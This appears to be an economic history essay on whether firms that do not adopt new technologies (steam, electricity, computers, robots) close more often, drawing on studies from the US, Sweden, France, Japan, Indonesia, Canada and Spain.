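These simulations measure how fast a technology spreads, not how many firms fail for lack of it. Faster adoption can mean fewer failures, because a technology that is cheap to install may spread within a year mainly through existing firms, leaving few non-adopters to drive out. Hornbeck and colleagues mention large language models as a recent technology that small firms can use without large fixed investments. That would suggest rapid adoption, but not necessarily many closures.

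### Swedish workshops and factories

Evidence from Sweden is less favorable to non-adopters. Berger and Ostermeyer (2024), in *Firm survival and the rise of the factory*, followed Swedish manufacturing establishments from 1864 to 1890, when mechanized factories replaced small artisan workshops. Almås, Berger and colleagues, in *Historical manufacturing census of Sweden*, describe the country's annual returns as among the earliest such data on individual establishments. Annual returns can record a workshop that opened in one year and closed three years later, which the less frequent American census would often miss.

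In Sweden, workshops without machinery could compete with factories early in the period. Later, factories were clearly more likely to survive, and Berger and Ostermeyer conclude that this difference explains most of the shift to factories.

Suppose workshops start as 90% of establishments, and new workshops and factories open in proportion to the number of each already operating. If 10% of workshops and 8% of factories closed each year, workshops would still make up about 84% of establishments after 26 years. If 13% of workshops closed each year instead, their share would fall to about 68%. So if the workshops' share fell sharply mainly because they closed more often than factories, the gap in annual closure rates was probably more than two percentage points, at least in the later years. It could still have been much too small to make workshops close rapidly.

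Berger and Ostermeyer attribute the Swedish factories' advantage mainly to their larger scale, higher output per worker and use of technology, so the comparison covers more than the choice of power source. A workshop that bought a steam engine but stayed small would have gained only part of that advantage, and might have been worse off. In the mid-nineteenth century, the median industrial establishment in Sweden had about five workers, far too few to make steam worthwhile.

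According to Lund University, Ostermeyer found that the right to form a corporation mainly helped small rural establishments grow large enough for steam to be profitable. Corporations could presumably raise money for engines more easily. If so, some of the Swedish workshops that failed may have lacked capital rather than the will to modernize, and advice to adopt steam would have helped them little.

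### French cotton mills that adopted and still closed

In French cotton spinning, the firms that disappeared had already adopted the new technology. Before mechanization, people spun cotton by hand at home. Juhász and colleagues explain that cotton-spinning firms appeared only with the new machines, around 1800, because the machines had to be used in factories. Every cotton-spinning plant in their records had therefore adopted the technology. The non-adopters were households, which don't appear in the records as firms.

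Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) found in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* that the industry's productivity rose because its least productive plants disappeared. They used surveys of French plants from 1800 and 1840. In 1800, productivity was low on average and varied widely between plants. Owners were still learning by trial and error how to organize a factory, including how to lay out the building and machines. As this knowledge spread, new plants opened with better layouts, and by 1840 few of the worst performers were left.

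In other French industries where firms could introduce new technology without reorganizing production, productivity growth did not come from the weakest plants closing. The difficulty of organizing a new kind of workplace is therefore a more likely explanation for what happened in cotton than a general failure of weak firms.

Comparing surveys taken forty years apart shows that a cotton spinner could buy the right machines, arrange them badly and lose to a newcomer who had learned from others' mistakes, a risk that the phrase "adopt or die" leaves out. The comparison can't show when each plant closed or whether its owner made money first.

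### Why the three countries differ

American water mills were already mechanized, so switching to steam changed what turned the millstones or the saw but little else about the work. Swedish artisan workshops had no powered machinery, so factories could produce far more per worker than they could. Both the mills and the workshops count as non-adopters of the newer technology, but the workshops were probably much further behind their competitors.

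The stage of the transition also matters. The American sample ends in 1880, when about 45% of mills used steam, so it doesn't cover the years when water mills became a small minority. Firms that keep an old technique tend to lose customers faster once most of their rivals have switched. This fits the Swedish workshops' later decline, and possibly the American results for the 1870s, when low water power reduced the survival of water mills but not of steam mills.

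Early adopters also face risks that later ones can avoid. Some American mills took on an engine's overhead before they had enough customers to pay for it, and many French spinners built factories before anyone knew the best way to run one. When such firms fail, they raise the exit rate of adopters. Later, engines are cheaper, good layouts are well known, and many of the weakest early adopters have already closed. A study of an industry's first decades with a technology could therefore find that adopters closed more often than non-adopters, and a study of the same industry twenty years later could find the opposite.

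## Factory records from electrification

Electric motors, like the steam engines that replaced waterwheels, at first changed little about the work besides its source of power. Most of the benefit came later, when motors let manufacturers rearrange the whole factory. The date a factory bought its first motor is therefore a poor guide to when it gained an advantage over its rivals.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

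In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or waterwheel drove every machine in the building. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* describes the system using engineering journals of the time. The engine or wheel turned metal line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

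Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Factories usually put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

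These stages overlapped for decades. Unit drive often needed motors with a combined capacity five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group of machines. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Some older plants kept electrically driven line shafts until the 1960s.

### Why the layout mattered more than the power bill

Engineers estimated that the old system used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power just to turn the shafts. But energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even free power would have saved a factory very little.

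Unit drive let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the building. Cranes could travel overhead where belts used to run, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging its shafts. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Its chief electrician estimated that output rose 15%, which was worth far more than the power saved. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

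One professor of the time reported that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Such figures are probably too high for the average factory. They come largely from engineers' meetings, where people with a success to report were more likely to speak and some speakers sold electrical equipment.

### The national curve and the long delay

Electricity supplied less than 10% of the power used in American factories in 1900 and almost 80% by 1930. The table, calculated from Devine's figures, shows that rise alongside output per hour of work and the capacity of the steam engines that still drove machines directly.

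| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 8.0 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 | 220 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but the capacity of the steam engines fell only 4%. Factories as a whole added motors much faster than they scrapped engines. Some of the engines may have stood idle, since the figures measure capacity and not use. Even so, 4.2 million horsepower of steam engines still drove machines directly in 1939, nearly as much as in 1889. Salter's rule predicts this for equipment that owners have already paid for.

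Output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year in the 1910s and by between 5% and 6% a year in the 1920s, about four decades after the first factory motors. The economic historian Paul David's 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made this delay famous and used it to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. David argued that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Many owners therefore added motors to buildings designed for shafts, and the full gain required new plants and engineers who knew how to design them. In later work with Gavin Wright, David argued that existing steam and water equipment limited what established factories could gain from electricity.

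If David was right, a factory that kept its steam engine in 1905 was not far behind a neighbor that had just bought an electric motor to turn its existing shafts. New plants laid out for electricity were more dangerous competitors, but they were rare for many years.

### Cotton mills in North Carolina

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses the annual reports of North Carolina's labor department in place of the missing census returns. The reports listed each factory's workers, output and power sources. The study follows 714 cotton mills. In 1905, 5% of the mills used electricity and 82% used steam. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% used steam.

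Electric mills produced 13% more per worker than other mills, and their total factor productivity was 12% higher. Mills that electrified may already have been better managed, so Damron compared the change in each mill's performance after it electrified with the change over the same years at mills that did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between mills. The gains were then about 10% in output per worker and 9% in total factor productivity, so lasting differences explain perhaps a quarter of the raw gap. The method can't remove the effect of differences that change over time. For example, a mill might have hired a better manager just before it electrified, and both changes could have raised its productivity.

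The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in total factor productivity runs from about 1% to 17%. A gain of 9% would lower unit costs by about 8%, slightly less than the 10% cost gap used earlier to show why some laggards survive and others don't.

Mills that electrified installed more power and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of their gain in total factor productivity, which already accounts for both. They were no more likely to run night shifts, and their cloth wasn't noticeably better. The state's reports contain no floor plans, so Damron infers by elimination that the gain came from rearranging the machines.

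Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. This evidence is weaker than the before-and-after comparison because it compares different mills with one another, but it fits David and Wright's argument that old equipment held back established factories. It also means that many mills counted as adopters of electricity had gained almost nothing from it yet.

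### Who adopted late

Mills that ran only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to have electrified by the next report. A mill with its own waterfall paid little for each additional hour of power, so it would have saved less by switching. Larger mills also switched sooner, probably because they could spread the cost of conversion over more output. A mill's earlier productivity made no detectable difference to whether it electrified, which is some evidence that the more productive mills weren't adopting first.

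Outside textiles, location and money both affected whether factories used electricity. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use it than those more than 70 kilometers away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometers away were not. In large parts of the state, factory owners could not buy electricity and would have had to generate their own. In 1915 corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than businesses with a single owner. The gap was 9 points among businesses in the same industry, and 3 points among those that had also invested similar amounts of capital.

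Of the 136 cotton mills that entered after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of these had bought an existing factory, five were in towns where no other mill had electricity, and one belonged to a firm that already ran an older steam-powered mill. No reason is recorded for the other ten. Most of the explained cases look like sensible responses to circumstances, much like small mills' continued choice of waterwheels after steam arrived.

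### What the records reveal about closures

Damron's study does not measure closures, and the rise from 5% to 83% doesn't show how many mills closed. At the 8% yearly turnover in the earlier example, new electric mills alone would have produced that rise in 21 years, even if no existing mills had converted and mills without electricity had closed no more often than others. Many mills did convert, and the before-and-after estimates depend on them.

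The figures for other industries give an upper limit on the closure rate. Damron traced 1,140 factories outside textiles from 1915 to 1920. At the start, 24% had electricity, so about 870 factories without it in 1915 were still open in 1920. The study's 1915 data cover about 3,300 factories outside textiles. Even if none of them had electricity, at least a quarter of those without it survived, so no more than about 24% closed each year on average.

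The true rate was probably much lower. Some of the 3,300 already had electricity, and many survivors can't be traced because the reports listed them under a different name. One pottery appears as "Jug Town" in 1915 and as "W. M. Penland" in 1918. Even the maximum of 24% is less than half the rate needed for rapid closure. But these figures can't show whether non-adopters closed more often than adopters.

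No study of these decades appears to directly compare the closure rates of factories with and without electric power. Research on Japan comes closest, but it records closures by town rather than by power source.

### Cheap power and the challenge to the long delay

A different explanation for the delay is that electricity was not worth buying in most places until it became cheap. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues tested this in *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), using census figures for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Until power companies could transmit electricity cheaply over long distances, factories near hydroelectric plants had a large advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power.

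The researchers compared power-intensive industries with others in the same county and tested whether the gap between them grew faster within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant. This separates the effect of electricity from anything that helped a whole county or a whole industry. Near the plants, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, output per worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use had gained about 10% on one at the 25th percentile, relative to the same two industries farther from hydropower. Factories near the plants also bought more machinery and changed their mix of workers within about ten years.

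When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the long delay that David described. So electricity could raise productivity within a decade where power was cheap, even though it took longer nationally. The gains are hard to date more precisely because the figures come mostly from censuses ten years apart.

These figures cover whole industries in a county, so they can't show how much of the gain in output per worker came from existing factories improving, weak ones closing or better ones opening. Damron's before-and-after comparison shows that some of the gain came from factories that converted.

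If old buildings delayed electrification, an established factory could fall behind a new one across the street. If the price of power caused the delay, local competitors were waiting too, so a mill that sold only nearby was fairly safe until the power lines arrived. A mill that sold nationally could still lose customers to factories near cheap hydroelectric power. Both obstacles were probably real, since in North Carolina partial electrification brought little gain and distance from a power plant also slowed adoption.

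### Why purchased power helped small plants and newcomers

Steam power favored large plants because steam engines had high fixed costs. Reichardt (2025), in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*, estimates that an average American steam engine, of about 50 horsepower, cost $1,378 a year to own, run and maintain, excluding fuel, as much as employing three or four unskilled workers. For an electric motor of the same size running on purchased power, the equivalent cost was about 2% of one worker's yearly wage. A 10-horsepower steam engine also burned more than twice as much coal per unit of power as a 100-horsepower one, while small electric motors were nearly as efficient as large ones.

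By 1929 plants of all sizes in a sample of American industries used electric motors at nearly the same rate, although many large ones generated their own power. Reichardt used differences between states in coal and river resources to estimate how steam power and purchased electricity affected plant size. A 1% increase in steam capacity made the average plant about 1.1% larger, and a 1% increase in motors running on purchased power made it about 0.4% smaller.

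Markets therefore tended to have room for more plants with purchased electricity than with steam. Help with purchased electricity was also easy to get, which made it easier for laggards to catch up. From 1905, for example, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free, according to Devine.

North Carolina's cotton mills seem to contradict this, because the larger ones electrified first. But those mills already had an engine or a waterwheel and had to rewire a building to convert. A motor on purchased power was the cheapest way to start for a new firm or a workshop with no engine.

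Japan's records show how much newcomers mattered. In *Connecting to Electricity*, Kotani (2025) studied Japanese municipalities as power lines spread across the country. The share with electricity rose from 4% in 1909 to 93% in 1924. Power companies might have gone first to places that were already growing, so Kotani used the height and flow of local rivers to isolate differences in access unrelated to demand. Before the lines arrived, river power had no detectable effect on the number of factories.

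Having electricity by 1914 led to a municipality gaining about two more factories with at least ten workers by 1919. The average municipality gained 0.3 such factories. Newly opened factories made up 70% of the extra factories using motors and provided 87% of the extra jobs. As with steam in American milling, the new technology spread largely through businesses that used it from the start.

Kotani's figures also imply that electricity increased exits. Access to electricity brought about 2.7 new factories per municipality but a net increase of only 2.0, so about 0.7 more existing factories disappeared than would have without it. The average municipality lost about 0.3 factories over the decade, so the effect is large if it is real. But the 0.7 figure is the difference between two imprecise estimates, and a factory that shrank to nine workers would count as an exit. The figures also don't show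 whether the factories that disappeared lacked motors or had them and still lost out to newcomers.

### The decline of cotton in New England

New England's cotton industry is probably the best example from this period of firms dying out because they didn't adopt electricity. Many Massachusetts mills closed in the 1920s while the industry kept growing in the South. According to Damron, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills in 1929, but only 41% in Massachusetts mills. Damron suggests that the South benefited from starting late, because its new mills could install electricity from the beginning while New England's owners had already invested in older equipment.

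The difference in electrification was probably smaller than those two percentages suggest, because they leave out electricity that mills generated themselves. In 1929, self-generated power ran more than a third of the electric motor capacity in American factories. A Massachusetts mill with its own generator could have had a motor on every loom without buying any electricity. Purchased electricity supplied a little over half of primary power in American manufacturing that year, so the Massachusetts mills were not far below the average.

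The cotton industry also began moving south too early for electricity to have been the original cause. It was already growing quickly there in the 1880s and 1890s. North Carolina's mills still ran overwhelmingly on steam in 1905, so Southern owners were winning business with the same kind of engines that New England used.

Southern mills gained more from lower wages and longer hours than a mill gained from electrifying. A 10% increase in output per worker lowers the labor cost of each yard of cloth by about 9%, so a southern mill that paid 9% lower wages would have saved as much as a mill that electrified. The actual wage gap was much wider. Massachusetts also limited women to 48 hours a week from 1919, while North Carolina allowed 60, so a mill owner there could run the same machines up to 25% longer each week without adding a second shift.

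Failing to electrify could still have closed some mills, because a firm already losing money to high wages can't easily absorb another 8% in costs. But the industry's decline may also have discouraged electrification. A Massachusetts owner who expected to lose to southern competitors had little reason to rewire an old mill, which may partly explain the low figure for 1929. A fair test would compare electric and non-electric mills within Massachusetts, where both faced the same wages and laws. Without that comparison, the decline of New England cotton is weak evidence that failing to electrify closed mills.

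### Car plants in the Depression

Census returns for individual plants do survive for 1929 to 1935, and the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff used them to study American car manufacturing. They found that many plants closed for good in those years, especially small plants that had not adopted mass production. Switching to mass production is closer to Mark Cuban's stricter standard of adoption.

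Electricity was only one part of mass production. Henry Ford said that "modern industry could not be carried on with the belt and line shaft," because separate motors let factories put each machine where it was needed. But by 1929 most American factories used electric motors, so a small car plant could have had plenty of them and still built cars largely by hand.

The timing of the closures makes it hard to say how much the old methods were to blame. American vehicle production fell by about three-quarters between 1929 and 1932, and many of the small plants made expensive cars that few people could still afford. Their small size was also a disadvantage in itself. Their closures suggest that a firm with outdated methods can last for years in a growing market and then fail quickly when sales collapse. If so, the harm from not adopting would depend heavily on the economy, and a study of prosperous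 years could miss much of it.

### A modern test in Indonesia

Java, Indonesia's most populous island, electrified recently enough that researchers can follow individual firms as the power grid reached them. *Does Electrification Cause Industrial Development?* (Kassem 2018) uses yearly records of manufacturers with at least 20 employees from 1990 to 2000. In that time, the share of Java's villages and urban neighborhoods close to a grid substation rose from about 43% to 71%.

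The government tended to extend the grid to places where it expected demand to grow, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Kassem instead worked out the cheapest route for a grid connecting the main power plants in Java's older separate networks, many of them built under Dutch rule. Places near this hypothetical route were more likely to get power because they were cheaper to connect, whatever their prospects. Kassem also accounted for distance to cities, roads and the coast.

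Access to the grid added about 0.9 manufacturers per locality, roughly doubling the average. It raised the rate at which firms opened and, by a smaller amount, the rate at which they closed. Average productivity rose too. Kassem argues that the grid made it cheaper to start a firm, and that the added competition drove out the less productive ones.

Firms beyond the reach of the grid therefore closed less often than firms in electrified places, probably because fewer competitors opened near them. This resembles the result for American counties where steam was common, and a simple version of "adopt or die" would predict the opposite difference between places. Kassem also found that the growth in electrified places was not just activity drawn away from the rest of Java.

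The study compares places with and without grid access, so it does not show whether firms that stayed unconnected in an electrified village closed more often than their connected neighbors. Many firms that the grid had not yet reached already ran electric machinery on private generators, at a higher cost per unit of power. Around 1990, private generators, mostly owned by manufacturers, made up about 40% of Indonesia's generating capacity.

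## Plant surveys from the spread of computers in manufacturing

In 1988 the US Census Bureau asked roughly 10,000 manufacturing plants which new technologies they used, and its 1992 census of manufacturers recorded which of them were still open. These records allow a more direct comparison between adopters and non-adopters of computers than is possible for any earlier technology. Few records of electrification, for example, show both how a factory was powered and when it closed.

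### The 1988 survey and its repeat

According to *Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Dunne, 1991), the Bureau drew its sample for the Survey of Manufacturing Technology from about 40,000 plants with at least 20 employees in five industries: fabricated metal products, industrial machinery, electronic and electrical equipment, transportation equipment, and instruments. It mailed the survey to 10,526 plants and received 9,682 replies. Of the plants that did not reply, only 121 refused to answer, and the rest had gone out of business or could not be located.

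The survey covered 17 technologies, most of which relied on computers. They included computer-aided design, programmed machine tools, robots, automated storage, inspection sensors and networks linking parts of the factory floor. Plants reported only whether they used each technology, so a plant trying out one robot was counted the same as one that used many. In 1988, 24% of plants used none of the 17, and 23% used at least five. A little over 30% of plants with fewer than 100 employees used none, compared with 1.5% of plants with 500 or more.

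The Bureau repeated the survey in 1993 with 8,336 plants. McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms (1996) compared the two surveys in *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* and found that some technologies had spread quickly in the five years between them, while others had become less common.

| Technology | Plants using it in 1988 | Plants using it in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided design | 39% | 59% |
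| Programmed machine tools | 41% | 47% |
| Networks for technical data | 19% | 29% |
| Programmable controllers | 32% | 30% |
| Simple robots that move parts | 8% | 9% |
| Driverless factory vehicles | 1.5% | 1.1% |

About 24,100 plants in these industries lacked computer-aided design in 1988, and about 17,700 lacked it in 1993. If 54% of the non-adopters had closed each year, as rapid closure requires, only about 500 of the original 24,100 would have remained by 1993. Some of the 17,700 were new plants, so researchers had to follow individual plants to find out how many of the old ones survived.

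### How many low-technology plants survived

In *Trade, Technology, and Plant Performance*, Commerce Department economists Jensen and Musick (1996) matched the 1988 survey to the censuses of 1987 and 1992. They called a plant high-tech if it used more of the 17 technologies than the median plant of its size, and low-tech otherwise. High-tech meant using at least two technologies for a plant with fewer than 100 employees, and at least nine for the largest plants.

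Of 5,661 low-tech plants, 4,335 (77%) were still operating in 1992, compared with 85% of the high-tech plants. The table, calculated from Jensen and Musick's figures, gives the results by size.

| Employees in 1987 | Low-tech plants | Still open in 1992 | High-tech plants | Still open in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,742 | 1,946 (71%) | 2,022 | 1,630 (81%) |
| 100 to 249 | 1,395 | 1,081 (77%) | 1,081 | 938 (87%) |
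| 250 to 499 | 668 | 555 (83%) | 477 | 418 (88%) |
| 500 or more | 856 | 753 (88%) | 673 | 623 (93%) |
| All | 5,661 | 4,335 (77%) | 4,253 | 3,609 (85%) |

A plant had to be open in 1988 to answer the survey, so nearly all of these closures must have happened in the following four years or so. That means about 6.5% of low-tech plants closed each year, compared with 4% of high-tech plants. The gap of 2.5 percentage points is a little wider than in the earlier example of a moderate penalty (10% a year instead of 8%). It is also larger in relative terms, because the low-tech plants' closure rate was about 60% higher, but it is still far from rapid closure.

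Even if technology explained the whole gap in closure rates, most of the low-tech plants that closed would have closed anyway. In total, 1,326 low-tech plants closed, and about 860 would have closed at the high-tech plants' rate. The difference, about 470 plants, is one in twelve of all low-tech plants.

The top row is the best guide to what happened to non-adopters, because a low-tech plant of that size used at most one technology. A low-tech plant with 500 or more employees could be using eight, so the comparison among large plants is between moderate and heavy users.

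According to Dunne, 58% of the surveyed plants belonged to firms that owned more than one plant. When one of these plants closed, its owner may have moved the work to another site.

### Size and exports mattered as much

Large plants used more technology and closed less often, so the effects of size and technology on survival are hard to separate. *The Role of Technology Use in the Survival and Growth* (Doms, Dunne and Roberts, 1995), an earlier study of plants in the 1988 survey, found that plants with advanced technology grew faster and were less likely to fail, even after adjusting for age and productivity. But the results for technology were sensitive to whether the study also adjusted for size.

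It isn't clear that comparisons of survival should adjust for plant size. Large plants may survive because they have more customers and better credit, and buy robots because they can afford them. In that case, the adjustment removes a correlation that the robots didn't cause. But if technology helped some plants become large, the adjustment removes part of its effect on survival.

Jensen and Musick avoided much of the difficulty by comparing each plant with others of similar size. After further adjustments for size and industry, they estimated that among plants that didn't export, high-tech ones were 7.9 percentage points more likely to survive than low-tech ones. So size doesn't explain the whole gap. In the table, though, survival differs more by size than by technology. Low-tech plants with 250 to 499 employees survived slightly more often than high-tech plants with fewer than 100.

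Plants that exported were also more likely to survive. Among plants that didn't export, 71% of the low-tech ones survived, compared with 81% of the high-tech ones. Among exporters, the figures were 85% and 89%. Low-tech exporters survived more often than high-tech plants that sold only at home, partly because exporters were larger. Some of the exporters' advantage may have been temporary, since the dollar fell during these years and made American goods cheaper abroad.

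Low-tech plants that survived did grow more slowly. After adjusting for size, industry and exports, Jensen and Musick found that employment grew 12 percentage points less at low-tech plants than at high-tech plants over the five years, and sales grew 8 points less. Most surviving plants were cutting jobs in this period, so slower growth at a typical low-tech plant meant deeper cuts. Among plants that didn't export, low-tech ones lost 16% of their jobs on average and high-tech ones lost 4%.

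### Were the adopters already better plants?

Jensen and Musick were careful to say that their results don't establish causation. Self-selection could account for part of the gap.

McGuckin and colleagues tested this using productivity. In the 1988 survey, each additional technology was associated with about 1.5% more output per worker, after adjustments for size, age, industry, equipment and skills. If technology was responsible for the difference between plants, a plant's productivity should rise when it adds technologies, so they then checked whether it did in the 1,708 plants that had answered both surveys.

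Each technology a plant added was associated with a productivity gain of only 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers allowed for each plant's starting productivity and technology, the estimate rose to 0.7%, which is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. They concluded that technology probably does some good, but that plants using it did better mainly because good plants were more likely to use it.

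Output per worker rose by 21% at plants that used none of the 17 technologies in either year, nearly twice the average increase and more than in any other reported group. These plants had started far behind, however, and were still about a quarter below the average in 1993. The group was also small, as fewer than 180 of the 1,708 plants used none of the technologies in 1988. It includes only survivors, and non-adopters that failed to improve may have closed before the second survey.

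If self-selection exaggerated the 7.9-point survival gap as much as it seems to have exaggerated the productivity gap, the survival gap would shrink to between one and four points. This is only a rough guide, because survival and productivity may not respond to technology in the same way.

Misreporting would bias the results in the opposite direction. Between surveys, the average plant added or dropped about four technologies, but its total rose by less than one, and a third of plants reported fewer technologies in 1993 than in 1988. McGuckin and colleagues think much of this was plants trying a technology and then abandoning it, but some of it was surely misreporting. If the survey put some heavy users in the low-tech group and some light users in the high-tech group, the two groups would look more alike than they were, and both the survival gap and the productivity gains would look too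 small.

### Old plants adopted about as often as new ones

Unlike steam and electricity, computers in manufacturing did not spread largely through new businesses. Dunne found that a plant's age made little difference to whether it used the new technologies. Among plants with fewer than 100 employees, younger ones were more likely to use most of the technologies Dunne examined. But older plants were more likely to use robots and programmed machine tools. Among larger plants, age hardly mattered for the other technologies.

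Dunne pointed out that closures could produce this pattern. If young plants adopted technology more often but old plants without it kept closing, the remaining old plants would include an unusually large share of adopters, which would hide the difference.

The closure rates above suggest that this effect was small. Most of the 17 technologies had been available only since the early 1980s. If a group of plants started out half high-tech and half low-tech, and 4% of the high-tech plants and 6.5% of the low-tech plants closed each year, 55% of the surviving plants would be high-tech after eight years. Closures alone would have raised the share by only five points, so most of the old plants that used computers in 1988 must have adopted them after they opened.

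Many lagging plants also moved up to heavier use of technology. McGuckin and colleagues estimated that a plant using two technologies or fewer in 1988 had a nearly 60% chance of moving into a higher category of use by 1993. They also noted that the instruments industry had by far the largest increase in the number of plants, yet its technology use changed about as much as that of the other industries. This suggests that new plants weren't the main way computers entered these industries.

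The low cost of switching is probably part of the reason. Unlike a water mill converting to steam, a machine shop could buy one workstation or one programmed lathe, learn to use it, and keep the rest of its equipment. So an owner could wait to see what worked for other firms without falling too far behind to recover.

### The kind of technology and the timing

Counting technologies gives a robot and an office network equal weight, though some technologies may matter more for survival than others. Beede and Young (1996), in *Patterns of Advanced Technology Adoption and Manufacturing Performance*, looked at which technologies American plants combined instead of how many they had. Some combinations went with better performance, but McGuckin and colleagues report that the differences between combinations explained less than 2% of the variation among plants. These results therefore give little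 guidance on which technologies help a plant stay open.

The timing of adoption may matter too. Sinha and Noble (2008), in *The adoption of radical manufacturing technologies and firm survival*, studied more than 1,000 firms in an industry that adopted several major technologies over decades. For each technology they fitted a Bass curve, a standard S-shaped model of how an innovation spreads. Firms that adopted before the curve's inflection point, the moment when the technology was spreading fastest, had significantly lower mortality.

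In the Bass model, the inflection point comes when no more than half of the eventual adopters have adopted, so a firm could adopt after many of its competitors and still count as early. The result is unfavorable for firms that adopt in the second half of the process, which are usually considered safe under "adopt or die". But self-selection could also explain some of this result.

### Market share in Canada

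A plant that falls behind can lose customers for years before it closes, and Canadian records make it possible to track this. Baldwin and Sabourin (2002), in *Impact of the Adoption of Advanced ICTs on Firm Performance*, linked a 1998 technology survey to yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1988 to 1997. In an average industry, 47% of market share moved from some plants to others over those nine years. Plants that closed accounted for 30 percentage points of that loss, and plants that shrank but stayed open accounted for the other 17.

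Much of this turnover had little to do with inefficiency. Of the least productive quarter of plants in 1988, 55% had closed by 1997, but so had 38% of the most productive quarter. About half of the least productive plants that survived had moved out of the bottom quarter by then.

Technology use differed only modestly between more and less successful plants. Baldwin and Sabourin divided the surviving plants into two halves by change in market share. In the more successful half, 85% used at least one of 23 advanced technologies in 1998, compared with 74% in the less successful half. Even this gap may overstate the benefit of technology, because the comparison measures use at the end of the period, when successful plants had had nine years of extra sales with which to buy equipment.

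Technology seems to have affected market share mainly by raising productivity. Plants that combined software, hardware and communication networks became more productive relative to their industry. Once Baldwin and Sabourin accounted for productivity growth, technology use had no detectable separate link with market share. Together, all the factors they measured, including research, ownership and region, explained only 3% of the variation in how plants' shares changed. The rest came from factors such as changing tastes, lucky products and lost contracts.

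Their later study, *The effect of changing technology use on plant performance* (2004), shows that plants lost market share slowly when their productivity fell relative to their industry. Between 1993 and 1997, these plants lost about 9% of their share on average, while plants whose relative productivity rose gained 17%. A declining plant that started with 10% of its market would have fallen to about 9.1%, and at that rate it would take nearly thirty years to lose half its share. The 9% is an average for plants with falling relative productivity, whatever their technology, and some of them did much worse.

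In the 2004 study, plants that used two of the three kinds of technology in 1993 were significantly less likely to exit than plants that used none. The difference was not statistically significant for plants that used one kind or all three. This uneven pattern could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that each additional technology made a plant less likely to exit.

### What happens when competitors buy robots

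The studies described so far compare adopters with non-adopters. Later research on industrial robots examines how much a firm without the technology loses when its competitors adopt it, which is closer to what worries executives.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that were already performing better were more likely to buy robots. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers adjusted for this and estimated that a firm's output rose by 20% to 25% within four years of adopting robots. Its employment rose by about 10%, because the additional sales created more jobs than the robots replaced.

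Some of those sales came from competitors. According to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, a summary of the research, firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to half. The output of firms without robots and their chances of survival also fell. The 10% figure measures lost jobs, so it doesn't show how many firms closed.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found losses of a similar size in France. SciTechDaily reports that for every 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption by a firm's competitors, employment fell by 2.5% at firms that hadn't adopted robots. The Spanish result works out to about 2% per 10 points, although the two studies measure the spread of robots differently. Like the Spanish figure, the French one measures jobs and doesn't show how many firms closed.

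Robot use in French manufacturing rose by about 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, according to Robohub. The French estimate implies that a firm without robots would lose about 5% of its jobs in five years if its competitors adopted them at that pace, or ten jobs at a firm with 200 employees. The loss would be larger in an industry where nearly every other firm adopted robots, as the theory of market shares predicts.

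These losses also make the gap between adopters and non-adopters larger than the adopters' own gains. Suppose a firm that buys robots grows by 10% and its competitors shrink by 5% as a result. The gap is 15 percentage points, but the adopter gained only 10, and part of that came from its competitors. Each firm has a strong reason to adopt, even though the industry as a whole gains much less than the gap. In France, total employment in an industry fell by 3.2% when robot use rose by 20 percentage points, although the firms that adopted robots grew.

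Acemoglu et al. (2025), a review of research on robots, cites evidence that adopters in the Netherlands may also have expanded at the expense of their rivals. It notes that firms that adopted robots were typically more productive beforehand and often already on a different path from other firms. Some of the firms without robots were therefore probably losing ground before their competitors automated. Cheap imports or weak demand could also have pushed some firms in an industry to automate and others to shrink, in which case it would be wrong to blame robots for the losses.

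## Local market comparisons from the spread of the internet

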